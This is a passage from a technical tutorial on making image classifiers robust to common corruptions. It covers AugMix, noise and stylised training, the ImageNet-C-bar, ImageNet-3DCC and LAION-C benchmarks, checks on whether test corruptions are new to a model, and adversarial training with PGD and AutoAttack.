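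4. Repeat the whole procedure to get a second altered version.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to:

x_mix = m × x + (1 − m) × [w₁ × chain₁(x) + w₂ × chain₂(x) + w₃ × chain₃(x)]

The network then classifies all three versions of the image. Let p be its probabilities for the original, p₁ and p₂ its probabilities for the altered versions, and M the average of the three. The training loss is:

ℓ(p, y) + λ × [KL(p‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)] / 3

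KL(p‖M) is the sum, over all labels, of p × log(p/M). It is zero when p equals M and grows as they become more different. The part in square brackets, divided by three, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and λ sets its weight. This second term is called a consistency loss because it penalises different predictions for different versions of the same image.

Suppose there are only two labels, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, 0.6 on one altered version and 0.3 on the other. The average probability is 0.6, and with natural logarithms the three KL terms are 0.226, 0 and 0.184. The divergence is their mean, 0.137. If the probability were 0.9 on all three images, the divergence would be zero. The loss uses the correct label only for the clean image, so the altered versions affect training only through the divergence.

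Hendrycks and colleagues removed the operations that overlapped with ImageNet-C, including changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and used no noise or blur. However, Rusak and colleagues point out that posterised images look similar to JPEG-compressed ones, so the training operations are not completely separate from the test corruptions.

On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix cut the average error of four networks from 29.0 to 12.5 percent. AutoAugment, with the overlapping operations removed, lowered it only to 26.0 percent. Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, raised it slightly, to 30.2 percent. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, AugMix lowered the error from 55.6 to 38.3 percent with the same settings.

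### Stylised images, DeepAugment and PRIME

Stylised training changes the texture of the whole image. A program repaints each photograph in a randomly chosen artistic style, so that a cat keeps its outline but loses the look of fur. Engineers then train the network on both the repainted and original photographs. The idea is that the network will learn to rely on shape, which survives many corruptions that ruin texture. This explanation is disputed. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that large-scale evaluations have contradicted several assumptions about how preferences for shape or texture affect robustness.

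Rusak and colleagues compared noise training with networks that other researchers had released for AugMix and stylised training. All are versions of ResNet-50, and the figures are percentages of images classified correctly:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | AugMix | Stylised and original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.5 | 74.6 |
| All 15 ImageNet-C types | 39.2 | 49.4 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
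| The 12 types other than noise | 42.3 | 47.1 | 50.4 | 46.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 41 | 41 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 48 | 43 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 54 | 45 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 40 | 41 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 47 | 47 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 51 | 43 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 60 | 58 |

Training on Gaussian noise has the best average over all 15 corruption types only because of its lead on the noise types. AugMix is better on the other 12 and has the highest clean accuracy. It gains 12 points on contrast even though its training included no contrast changes. Stylised training lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points and does slightly worse than Gaussian noise training outside the noise types, although it helps with snow. None of the three methods helps much with fog.

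DeepAugment randomly alters the internal values of a second network that turns one image into another, such as one that compresses and restores pictures, then passes the training photographs through it. Each alteration produces a different distortion, including some that nobody would think to program. *PRIME* (2021) acknowledges that DeepAugment performs well but describes it as hard to understand and hard to run during training, when a program has to alter each batch as it arrives.

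*PRIME* itself uses simpler operations. It applies random filters, smooth random warps and random colour changes, then mixes the results much as AugMix does. Tests of its components showed that the mixing was crucial and the basic operations needed to be more diverse than those in AugMix. PRIME outperformed the other stand-alone methods of its time on corruption benchmarks.

### Protecting the first layers

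Two papers from 2026 modify the network's early layers instead of the training images. The first layer of an image network applies a set of small filters, each responding to a simple pattern such as an edge. *Suppress and Diversify* measures how much a filter's output changes under a corruption, relative to the change in the image. In a test on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, Yang and colleagues switched off half the filters in the first layer and retrained only the final step on clean images. Corruption reduced accuracy less when they kept the more stable half.

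Early in training, their method scores the first-layer filters between epochs by comparing their output on clean and corrupted images. It keeps the best set so far, giving later sets an increasing bonus because filters become better at telling objects apart as training proceeds. At the end of this phase, it replaces the less stable half of the filters with copies of the stable half, after shuffling the copies' colour channels and flipping or transposing them. Ordinary training then continues. The scoring takes about a third of a second, compared with 38 minutes for an epoch of training.

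ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2 to 42.7 percent and its mCE fell from 76.7 to 72.4 percent, but its clean accuracy fell from 75.7 to 74.5 percent. The corrupted images used for scoring had noise and altered contrast, which also appear in ImageNet-C. This overlap probably doesn't account for the whole gain, because RandAugment's general image changes helped ResNet-18 almost as much as noise and contrast did. RandAugment raised its accuracy from 32.9 to 34.7 percent, and noise and contrast raised it to 34.9 percent.

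The same group's *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early layers respond most consistently to clean and corrupted images near the start of training, and that this consistency declines as training continues on clean photographs. The paper offers two remedies. Early-Phase Stabilization freezes the early layers after a few epochs while the deeper layers keep learning. Asymmetric Weight Reversion saves a copy of the early layers, restores it later in training, and then lets those layers change only slowly. Freezing raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from the same 39.2 percent to 42.5 percent, and reversion raised it to 43.1 percent.

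The paper's own tests raise a doubt about the explanation. When Yang and colleagues froze the layers at different points between epoch 0 and epoch 40, later freezing gave slightly lower robustness. Layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting values, so they can't preserve anything learned early in training. In *Suppress and Diversify*, adding random noise to the stable filters' weights worked nearly as well as flipping them (35.3 percent against 35.6 on ResNet-18). Both results fit a simpler explanation, that it helps to stop the early layers from adapting too closely to clean photographs.

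The gains are also less general than the ImageNet-C scores suggest. ImageNet-C-bar contains ten other corruption types. The table shows the mCE on both test sets when each method was added to AugMix. Each paper trained its own AugMix network for comparison.

| Training | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| AugMix with Suppress and Diversify | 74.9 | 68.1 | 75.4 |
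| AugMix (second paper) | 76.1 | 71.7 | 74.0 |
| AugMix with early freezing | 76.2 | 70.8 | 73.6 |
| AugMix with reversion | 74.1 | 68.9 | 75.1 |

The two methods with the largest gains on ImageNet-C did slightly worse on ImageNet-C-bar and lost clean accuracy. Early freezing gained less on ImageNet-C but improved results on both test sets without reducing clean accuracy. It looks like the safest of the three for an engineer who already uses AugMix and doesn't know which corruptions to expect, although the gain is under one point.

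The AugMix scores in these papers are also much worse than the mCE of 65 percent that Rusak and colleagues measured for the released network. Neither addition brings the retrained networks down to 65 percent. *Suppress and Diversify* used standard PyTorch modules, and the one for AugMix alters the images but doesn't add the consistency loss. This may explain part of the difference.

The lowest mCE on ImageNet-C in the two papers is 50.7 percent, for ConvNeXt-base, a newer and larger network than ResNet-50, trained with Suppress and Diversify. Its clean accuracy was 82.9 percent. Without the method, the same network had an mCE of 53.6 percent and a clean accuracy of 84.0 percent, so the method doesn't account for most of its advantage over ResNet-50. Part of that advantage probably comes from the training recipe, which runs longer and combines several kinds of augmentation. On ResNet-50, such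 a recipe lowered mCE from 76.7 to 66.5 percent and raised clean accuracy from 75.7 to 80.7 percent. Yang and colleagues state that they tested only networks and datasets of moderate size, so 50.7 percent is not a limit for current classifiers.

### Choosing the settings

Fine-tuning an existing classifier on noise is the least compute-intensive way to start. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, should be small. Rusak and colleagues began at 0.001, the final rate in the network's original training.

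A noise strength (σ) of about 0.5 worked best for both ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a small network on handwritten digits, but other networks and image sizes may need a different value. A single strength is enough. When Rusak and colleagues instead drew σ at random from the five levels that ImageNet-C uses for Gaussian noise, accuracy on that noise rose from 58 to 67 percent, but accuracy on the 12 corruption types outside the noise family fell from 47.1 to 45.2 percent. The symptom of this mistake is that accuracy rises on noise but stays flat or falls on blur and weather. If the noise is too strong, the training loss on the noisy images is likely to stay high.

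**Share of clean images.** Keeping half of each batch clean is a reasonable default. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* warns that training on high-frequency changes considerably reduces clean accuracy, but with half the images clean, the drop was only 0.2 points. A larger drop suggests that the batches contain too few clean images or that the changes are too severe. In either case, accuracy on slightly brightened images should also drop, because these are nearly clean. AugMix doesn't need a separate share of clean images, since its loss already includes the original version of every image.

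**Number of corruption types.** Training on more corruption types helps if the new types differ from the old ones, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will handle unseen types. Geirhos and colleagues' networks were trained on eight types of image and still failed on a ninth. Random combinations, as in AugMix and PRIME, provide far more variety than a list of separate corruptions. If a network has high accuracy on the training types but near-chance accuracy on the validation types, it has learned little beyond the training corruptions. An engineer who expects dead pixels can also delete pixels at random during training.

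**Combining methods.** Pairing methods that help with different corruptions makes sense. Rusak and colleagues combined Gaussian noise with stylised images. On corruptions other than noise, Gaussian noise alone had gained 4.8 points and stylised training 4.3. Judging by the scores for each corruption type, the combination gained about eight points, nearly the sum of the two. Accuracy rose to 57 percent on fog, where neither method alone had exceeded 47 percent, and to 53 percent on contrast. But compared with noise alone, accuracy fell from 47 to 41 percent on defocus blur and from 42 to 36 percent on zoom blur. For a camera that often loses focus, noise alone would be the better choice, even though the combination has the higher average.

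## Checking that the test corruptions are new to the model

A classifier may already be familiar with a corruption that was left out of its training augmentations. One of the augmentations may resemble the test corruption, as uniform noise resembles Gaussian noise. The classifier may also start from a network pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, many of them already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed.

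### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, used motion blur to demonstrate the first problem. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single kind of image operation, and overlaid randomly altered copies of each image as AugMix does. None of the networks trained on motion blur, but overlaying several slightly shifted copies of an image makes it look blurred. Networks trained on geometric operations did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images, while colour operations didn't help.

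To measure this kind of resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a network trained with only ordinary augmentation. Its last hidden layer turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x), called features. They describe an operation t by how far it moves the features on average:

f(t) = average over images x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)]

Two operations are similar if f(t) is nearly the same for both, even if they change the pixels in different ways.

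An augmentation method draws many different operations at random, so there is more than one way to compare it with a corruption. The obvious choice is the distance between the two averages, but this turned out to be misleading. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in the mixture fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, yet the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. A network can learn from rare examples. They therefore measured the distance from the corruption to the closest operation in a large sample, which they call the minimal sample distance (MSD):

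MSD = minimum over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − average over draws c of f(c)‖

Suppose there are only two features, the corruption's average is at (4, 0), and the sampled augmentations are at (0, 3), (0, −3) and (4, 1). The distance between the corruption's average and the augmentations' average is about 2.7, but the MSD is 1 because the nearest augmentation, (4, 1), is 1 away from the corruption's average.

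Mintun and colleagues then took nine simple operations, trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets, and measured the rank correlation between the MSD and the error on CIFAR-10-C. This correlation is 1 when the networks fall in the same order on both measures and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. It was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. The exceptions were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). For these three types, a large MSD is weak evidence that the corruption is new to the classifier.

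A further experiment supports the view that the correlation is causal. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 random AugMix operations and trained networks on small subsets of them. About 100 operations chosen to be close to the test corruptions were enough to beat ordinary AugMix by roughly one point. Choosing the most distant operations lowered accuracy by about five points.

Some resemblances are hard to guess from the names of the operations. Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to a square patch of the image, is close to the noise corruptions, as expected. It is also close to frosted-glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels at random and so acts more like noise than blur.

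### ImageNet-C-bar

If an augmentation method succeeds because it resembles ImageNet-C, its advantage should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to find out:

1. They programmed 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, colour changes, noise and patterns that hide part of the image. Each had ten severities, all weak enough for people to recognise the object.
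2. They assembled 100,000 candidate test sets, each with ten corruption types at five severities. They accepted only sets on which an ordinary network's average error was within one percent of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. For every corruption in a candidate set, they found the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption in feature space, and averaged these distances over the set.
4. They ranked the 30 types by how much each contributed to the distance, repeated the procedure five times, and kept the ten types with the highest average contribution.

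Stronger distortions tend to lie farther away, so without the condition on average error in step 2, the procedure would probably have picked the most severe corruptions instead of the most unusual ones. The ten types it chose include a checkerboard that blanks out squares, waves of a single frequency, sparkles, and a ripple like light refracted through water. Mintun and colleagues fixed this procedure before they looked at how any augmentation method performed, so they did not select types that would make particular methods fail.

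The table gives plain error rates in percent for ResNet-50, with the improvement over ordinary training in brackets. ANT, a method by Rusak and colleagues, trains the model on noise that is adjusted to cause errors.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 (3.1) | 55.7 (2.0) |
| Stylised and original | 52.4 (5.7) | 55.8 (1.9) |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 (8.8) | 56.6 (1.1) |
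| AugMix | 49.2 (8.9) | 52.4 (5.3) |
| ANT | 48.8 (9.3) | 53.9 (3.8) |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 (11.5) | 51.0 (6.7) |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 (17.1) | 48.3 (9.4) |

On the new corruption types, Patch Gaussian lost almost all of its advantage and stylised training lost two-thirds, while AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of theirs. Patch Gaussian and AugMix had performed about equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix was clearly better on the new types. Mintun and colleagues attribute this to AugMix's breadth, since a method that produces many different kinds of image is more likely to produce something close to a new corruption.

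Even ImageNet-C-bar is not completely separate from the training operations. Every method reduced the error on "blue noise sample", which scatters dark pixels over the image, much like impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues suggest that their measure may not have detected this resemblance. On the eight types that remain without blue noise sample and the checkerboard, the error was barely lower for AutoAugment (57.3 percent) and Patch Gaussian (57.2 percent) than for ordinary training (57.4 percent), while AugMix lowered it to 54.3 percent.

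Mintun and colleagues checked whether ImageNet-C-bar is simply harder than ImageNet-C for every good network. They ran five networks that owe their robustness mainly to something other than augmentation, such as a different design or more training data. Three had lower error on ImageNet-C-bar, and the other two had error at most 1.1 points higher, so general difficulty doesn't explain the losses in the table.

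How much of its advantage AugMix loses on new corruptions may depend on its training. In 2026 tests by Yang and colleagues, a retrained AugMix network had an mCE 3.9 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and 4.6 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar. However, this network had gained far less on ImageNet-C than other versions of AugMix.

### ImageNet-3DCC

The fog and blur programs in ImageNet-C ignore how far away things are. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, wrote corruption programs that use the depth of the scene. Their fog program computes each pixel as

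I = R × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−β × d)

where R is the clean pixel, A is the light scattered by the fog, d is the distance to the object and β sets the thickness. With β at 0.05 per metre, 61 percent of the light from a car 10 metres away gets through, but only 5 percent from a car 60 metres away. Other programs blur only the near or far part of the scene, or make distant objects move less than close ones when the camera shakes.

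ImageNet photographs come without depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth with another network and used the estimates to build ImageNet-3DCC. The estimates are imperfect but usable. On a set of indoor scenes with known depth, a network's errors on corruptions made with estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on corruptions made with true depth.

Some comparisons between methods changed on ImageNet-3DCC. ANT was ahead of AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two performed about equally on ImageNet-3DCC. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helped much less than it did on ImageNet-C. The overall trends were still similar, as Kar and colleagues expected, because the two sets partly overlap. Consistent with this overlap, Yang and colleagues found that their Suppress and Diversify method, which had helped AugMix on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNet-C-bar, also lowered AugMix's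 mCE on ImageNet-3DCC by 2.0 points. ImageNet-3DCC is therefore more useful for checking whether a result holds under more realistic fog and blur than for testing a classifier on unfamiliar types of corruption.

### Test corruptions in the pretraining images

ImageNet-C was designed for networks trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are mostly clean. Many later classifiers start from a network such as CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions from a huge web collection. LAION-400M is a public collection of this kind, with about 400 million captioned images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) searched it for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related words, and easily found photographs with similar noise, blur, weather and compression damage.

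These images could explain why pretrained networks do well on ImageNet-C, but finding them doesn't prove that explanation. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, offers the same explanation for their tolerance of common corruptions, but only as a presumption. The best experiments on the question test changes of style, such as sketches and paintings, rather than corruptions.

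Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION for the closest image to each picture in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1 percent of the drawings, while the ImageNet training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04 percent. CLIP classified about 35 percent of the drawings correctly when LAION had nothing similar, and up to 69 percent when it had a duplicate. The researchers then removed every LAION image that was closer to a test picture than any ImageNet image was, and trained CLIP again. Accuracy dropped on some test sets but stayed high overall, so close matches could not account for most of CLIP's success.

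That experiment left many other drawings and paintings in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a stricter test, which used a program to separate natural photographs from artistic renditions. CLIP trained on 57 million natural photographs alone did significantly worse on renditions. The two experiments suggest that a network can benefit from having seen a style even when it has never seen anything close to the test picture. The same may well be true of blur. Testing this would require training the same network twice, once on ordinary web images and once on a version without blurred ones.

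### LAION-C

Li and colleagues took a different approach and invented corruptions that should be very rare on the web. LAION-C has six, each at five severities:

- Mosaic replaces small tiles of the picture with other photographs of a similar average colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments in the local colours.
- Glitched shifts rectangular regions sideways and moves the colour channels out of alignment.
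- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 by 14 grid.
- Geometric Shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.

The test has only 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take it too. It uses 273 photographs per class, which yield 131,040 corrupted images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models. They also tested two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a smaller sample.

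They also tested 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials between them. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The practice images had different distortions, so people could not get used to the test distortions beforehand. Each person worked through two sets of 300 images, with one distortion per set, so only about six people saw any given distortion.

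Li and colleagues also checked that the corrupted images still contain enough information to identify the object. They took ViT-H, a large network pretrained on two billion LAION images, and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the six distortions. The table shows its accuracy before and after fine-tuning, alongside the highest score for any network in the main results and the highest for any person. All figures are percentages averaged over the five severities.

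| Distortion | ViT-H before | ViT-H after | Best network | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 58.2 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 63.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 81.0 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 35.7 |

The large gains show that most of the images are solvable in principle, though the hardest ones may not be. At the highest severity of Stickers, where the patches cover about 92 percent of the object, ViT-H was right only 14.3 percent of the time even after fine-tuning, compared with 6.25 percent for guessing. Engineers who want to test recognition should probably leave that level out.

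The size of the gain is uncertain for two of the distortions. Li and colleagues also break the results down by severity, and the "before" figures in that breakdown don't match the table. They average 45.4 percent for Stickers and 12.3 percent for Geometric Shapes. The "after" figures are closer to the table, at 61.0 and 90.2 percent, so the conclusion that most images are solvable still holds.

### Are the LAION-C distortions really new?

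Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained networks than ImageNet-C. LAION contains images that resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions, networks score lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, and LAION-C images are farther from LAION in feature space.

The low scores are the weakest of the three pieces of evidence, because a corruption's difficulty doesn't show whether it is new to the model. In the fine-tuning experiment, ViT-H got only 67.4 percent of the Stickers images right even after training on that corruption, but 88.2 percent of the Luminance Checkerboard images without any training on it. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the difficulty of their two test sets. Li and colleagues chose severities at which accuracy ranges from almost perfect to chance, so the difference between ImageNet-C and LAION-C scores reflects both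 difficulty and novelty.

For the distance in feature space, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It summarises each set of images by the mean m of its features and their covariance matrix S, which records how the features vary together:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

The FID from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is farther from typical web images, but LAION may still contain examples of the distortions, since photo mosaics and glitch art are established genres online. FID compares whole collections, so a few thousand mosaics among hundreds of millions of images would hardly change it. Yet the experiment with impulse noise and motion blur showed that a network can learn a corruption from a very small share of its training images. FID also depends on which objects the photographs show, so the fairest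 comparison would apply both sets of corruptions to the same photographs and include the distance for the clean versions.

Pretraining can also make a distortion familiar when nothing in the data resembles it. The two best networks on LAION-C, with averages of 67.5 and 66.8 percent, belong to the EVA family. They learned by masked image modelling, in which the network predicts hidden patches of each picture. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain the strong results on Stickers and Geometric Shapes, which also hide parts of the picture. The evidence is mixed, however, because the larger BEiT-v2 network, which also learned from masked images, scored 43.8 percent on Stickers but only 11.8 percent on Geometric Shapes.

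Despite these doubts, LAION-C separates networks that score similarly on ordinary photographs. The best EVA network was 8.6 points ahead of a modern ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet images and 47.6 points ahead on LAION-C. The ranking also differs somewhat from the one on ImageNet-C. Among 40 networks that scored at least 60 percent on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so the two benchmarks ordered about one pair in six differently. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what the best classifiers could achieve in 2026.

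### What the human comparison adds

Averaged over the six distortions, the best network scored 67.5 percent, GPT-4o 54.1 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2 percent. The best human scores on each distortion averaged 55.2 percent. People did better than the networks on Mosaic and about as well on Glitched and Vertical Lines. At the highest severity of Vertical Lines, they beat every network. The networks' lead comes mostly from the other three distortions. The time limit may also have lowered people's scores.

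These results are good evidence that large pretrained networks can handle some very unusual distortions, and that they have improved on more than the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. They don't show how the networks do it. Li and colleagues think that when an image is heavily covered, some networks recognise the object from the background that remains visible. A classifier that identifies boats by the water around them would do well on this test but fail to recognise a boat in a car park.

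To see whether people and networks fail on the same images, Li and colleagues calculated the error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which the person and the network are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If a person is right on 50 percent of the images and a network on 60 percent, they will agree on 50 percent by chance. If they actually agree on 65 percent, κ is 0.3. A κ of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images. On LAION-C, κ stayed below about 0.45 for all model families, which suggests that the networks rely on different cues from people. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini often named something shown in one of the stickers.

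A low κ is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. Li and colleagues can't calculate this because they showed every participant different images, so they have only one human answer per image. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between people on an older set of distorted photographs that several people had classified. People agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them, which supports the view that networks see differently from people. But people agreed much less when the distortion was so strong that they could only guess. Some of the disagreement on LAION-C's highest severities may therefore be due to images too distorted to recognise.

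Differences between the classifier's errors and a person's matter most when the person is supposed to catch the classifier's mistakes. These differences let each correct the other, but they also keep an engineer from predicting where the classifier will fail by looking for images that people find difficult.

### A procedure for checking novelty

Engineers can combine these methods to check their own test:

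1. **Compare the augmentation with each test type.** Calculate the MSD from a large sample of the augmented images' operations; Mintun and colleagues used 100,000. The number has no absolute meaning, so compare it with the MSD for a pair that is known to be similar, such as sideways shifts and motion blur. Then look at the augmented and corrupted images side by side, especially for brightness, JPEG compression and pixelation, where the measure works poorly. Include any masking of patches during pretraining.

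2. **Search the pretraining data.** Search the captions for the name of the corruption and related words, then use corrupted test images to look for close matches in feature space. Such a search may return sharp photographs of the same object, so a person has to check the results. A small classifier trained to detect the corruption can also estimate how common it is in a random sample. If 10,000 random images contain no example, the true share is probably below 0.03 percent, but in a collection of 400 million that still allows for up to 120,000 images. When the developer keeps the pretraining data secret, treat every common corruption as familiar.

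3. **Add a deliberately unnatural type.** LAION-C supplies six, but its images have been public since 2025, and newer networks may have trained on them. Li and colleagues ask developers not to use them for training except for analysis. A new distortion is safer. Check that people can still name the object, and fine-tune a spare copy of the network on the distortion to see whether the images are solvable. Discard that copy afterwards. Changes to an existing program also belong in the write-up. *Back to Source* (2026), for example, applied the LAION-C distortions to other photographs but drew the mosaic tiles from 5,000 pictures instead of 50,000 to save memory, which may alter the difficulty.

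4. **Report the results with and without the suspect types.** For a network trained with Patch Gaussian, the suspect types in ImageNet-C are the three kinds of noise and frosted-glass blur. For a network pretrained on web images, all 15 types are suspect, and only the unnatural ones remain. If most of the improvement disappears without the suspect types, the classifier has learned to handle those corruptions, and there is little reason to expect the same improvement on others.

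## Training on perturbations chosen to be hard for the classifier

Noise training and AugMix choose their image changes at random, so much of the training uses changes the classifier already handles well. Other methods search for changes that make the current classifier fail and train on those. The best known is adversarial training, which looks for the worst small pixel change to each image. Researchers developed it as a defence against attackers, and they disagree about whether it also helps with ordinary corruptions such as blur and fog.

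### Projected gradient descent

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, write the objective of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters of the classifier f, δ is the change to the image, ε is the bound on its size, and E is the average over training images. The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the defender's. Solving the attacker's problem exactly is far too expensive for a large network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

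1. Start with δ at zero or at a random point within the bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its signs show whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss.
3. Move δ a short distance in the direction that increases the loss. Under an l-infinity bound, change every value by the same amount α, up or down according to the sign. Under an l2 bound, move a distance α along the gradient itself.
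4. Project δ back into the allowed set. Under an l-infinity bound, cut off any entry above ε or below −ε. Under an l2 bound, shrink the whole change to length ε if it is longer. Keep the pixel values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Suppose an image has only three pixel values, x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), and a linear classifier computes the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5. It assigns the correct label when s is positive, and gives that label a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s). The clean score is 0.4. To raise the loss, an attacker has to lower the score, which means lowering x₁ and x₃ and raising x₂. With ε = 0.12 and α = 0.05, PGD goes as follows:

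| Step | δ after projection | Score | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 0.400 | 0.599 |
| 1 | (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05) | 0.225 | 0.556 |
| 2 | (−0.10, 0.10, −0.10) | 0.050 | 0.512 |
| 3 | (−0.12, 0.12, −0.12) | −0.020 | 0.495 |

The third step would have moved each value to 0.15 from its start, but the projection cut this back to 0.12. The classifier now gives the wrong label. For a linear classifier, this perturbation is the worst case, because the score can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.12 × 3.5 = 0.42. A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD needs several steps and may still miss the worst case.

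The same calculation shows why random noise is a poor substitute for the search. A linear classifier for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 weights. If each weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and each pixel value changes by 8/255, or eight brightness levels, the worst choice of signs lowers the score by 47. Random signs typically move it by only 0.12, because most of the changes cancel out.

Adversarial training runs PGD on every batch against the classifier's current parameters, then updates the parameters using the altered images and their original labels. The perturbations have to be recomputed each time because every update changes which ones cause errors.

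Each PGD step requires about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten PGD steps takes roughly 11 times the usual computation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε, which only doubles the computation. The increase in training time can be smaller in practice. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on one graphics processor, and one-step adversarial training took 1.3 hours instead of 0.8 on CIFAR-10, and 5.8 hours instead of 3.9 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

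### AutoAttack and gradient masking

A classifier that survives PGD may still be easy to fool with a better search. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, therefore runs four attacks:

- a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss and reduces its own step size when progress stalls
- the same search with a different loss, aimed at one wrong label after another
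- a search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly after all four attacks. The tester doesn't have to tune any settings, which makes results from different laboratories easier to compare.

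The variety helps to expose gradient masking, in which harmful changes exist but following the gradient doesn't find them. For example, multiplying the weights and constant of the linear classifier above by 1,000 leaves every image's label the same but raises the clean score to 400. The probability of a wrong label becomes about 10^−174, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also rounds to zero, so PGD started from the clean image never moves and finds no harmful change, even though (−0.12, 0.12, −0.12) still fools the classifier. AutoAttack's second search avoids this problem by using a loss that divides by the spread of the outputs, so multiplying them all by 1,000 makes no difference. Square Attack avoids it by not using gradients.

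Masking can also come from rounding the pixel values, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, or from random processing inside the classifier. It leaves several signs. A black-box attack may succeed more often than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more. Random noise may cause errors that PGD missed. Accuracy may stay above chance at an l-infinity bound of 0.5, which is large enough to turn any image into uniform grey. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, screens models for some of these signs before the main attacks. For example, it compares white-box with black-box results, using a threshold of 0.15 for the difference.

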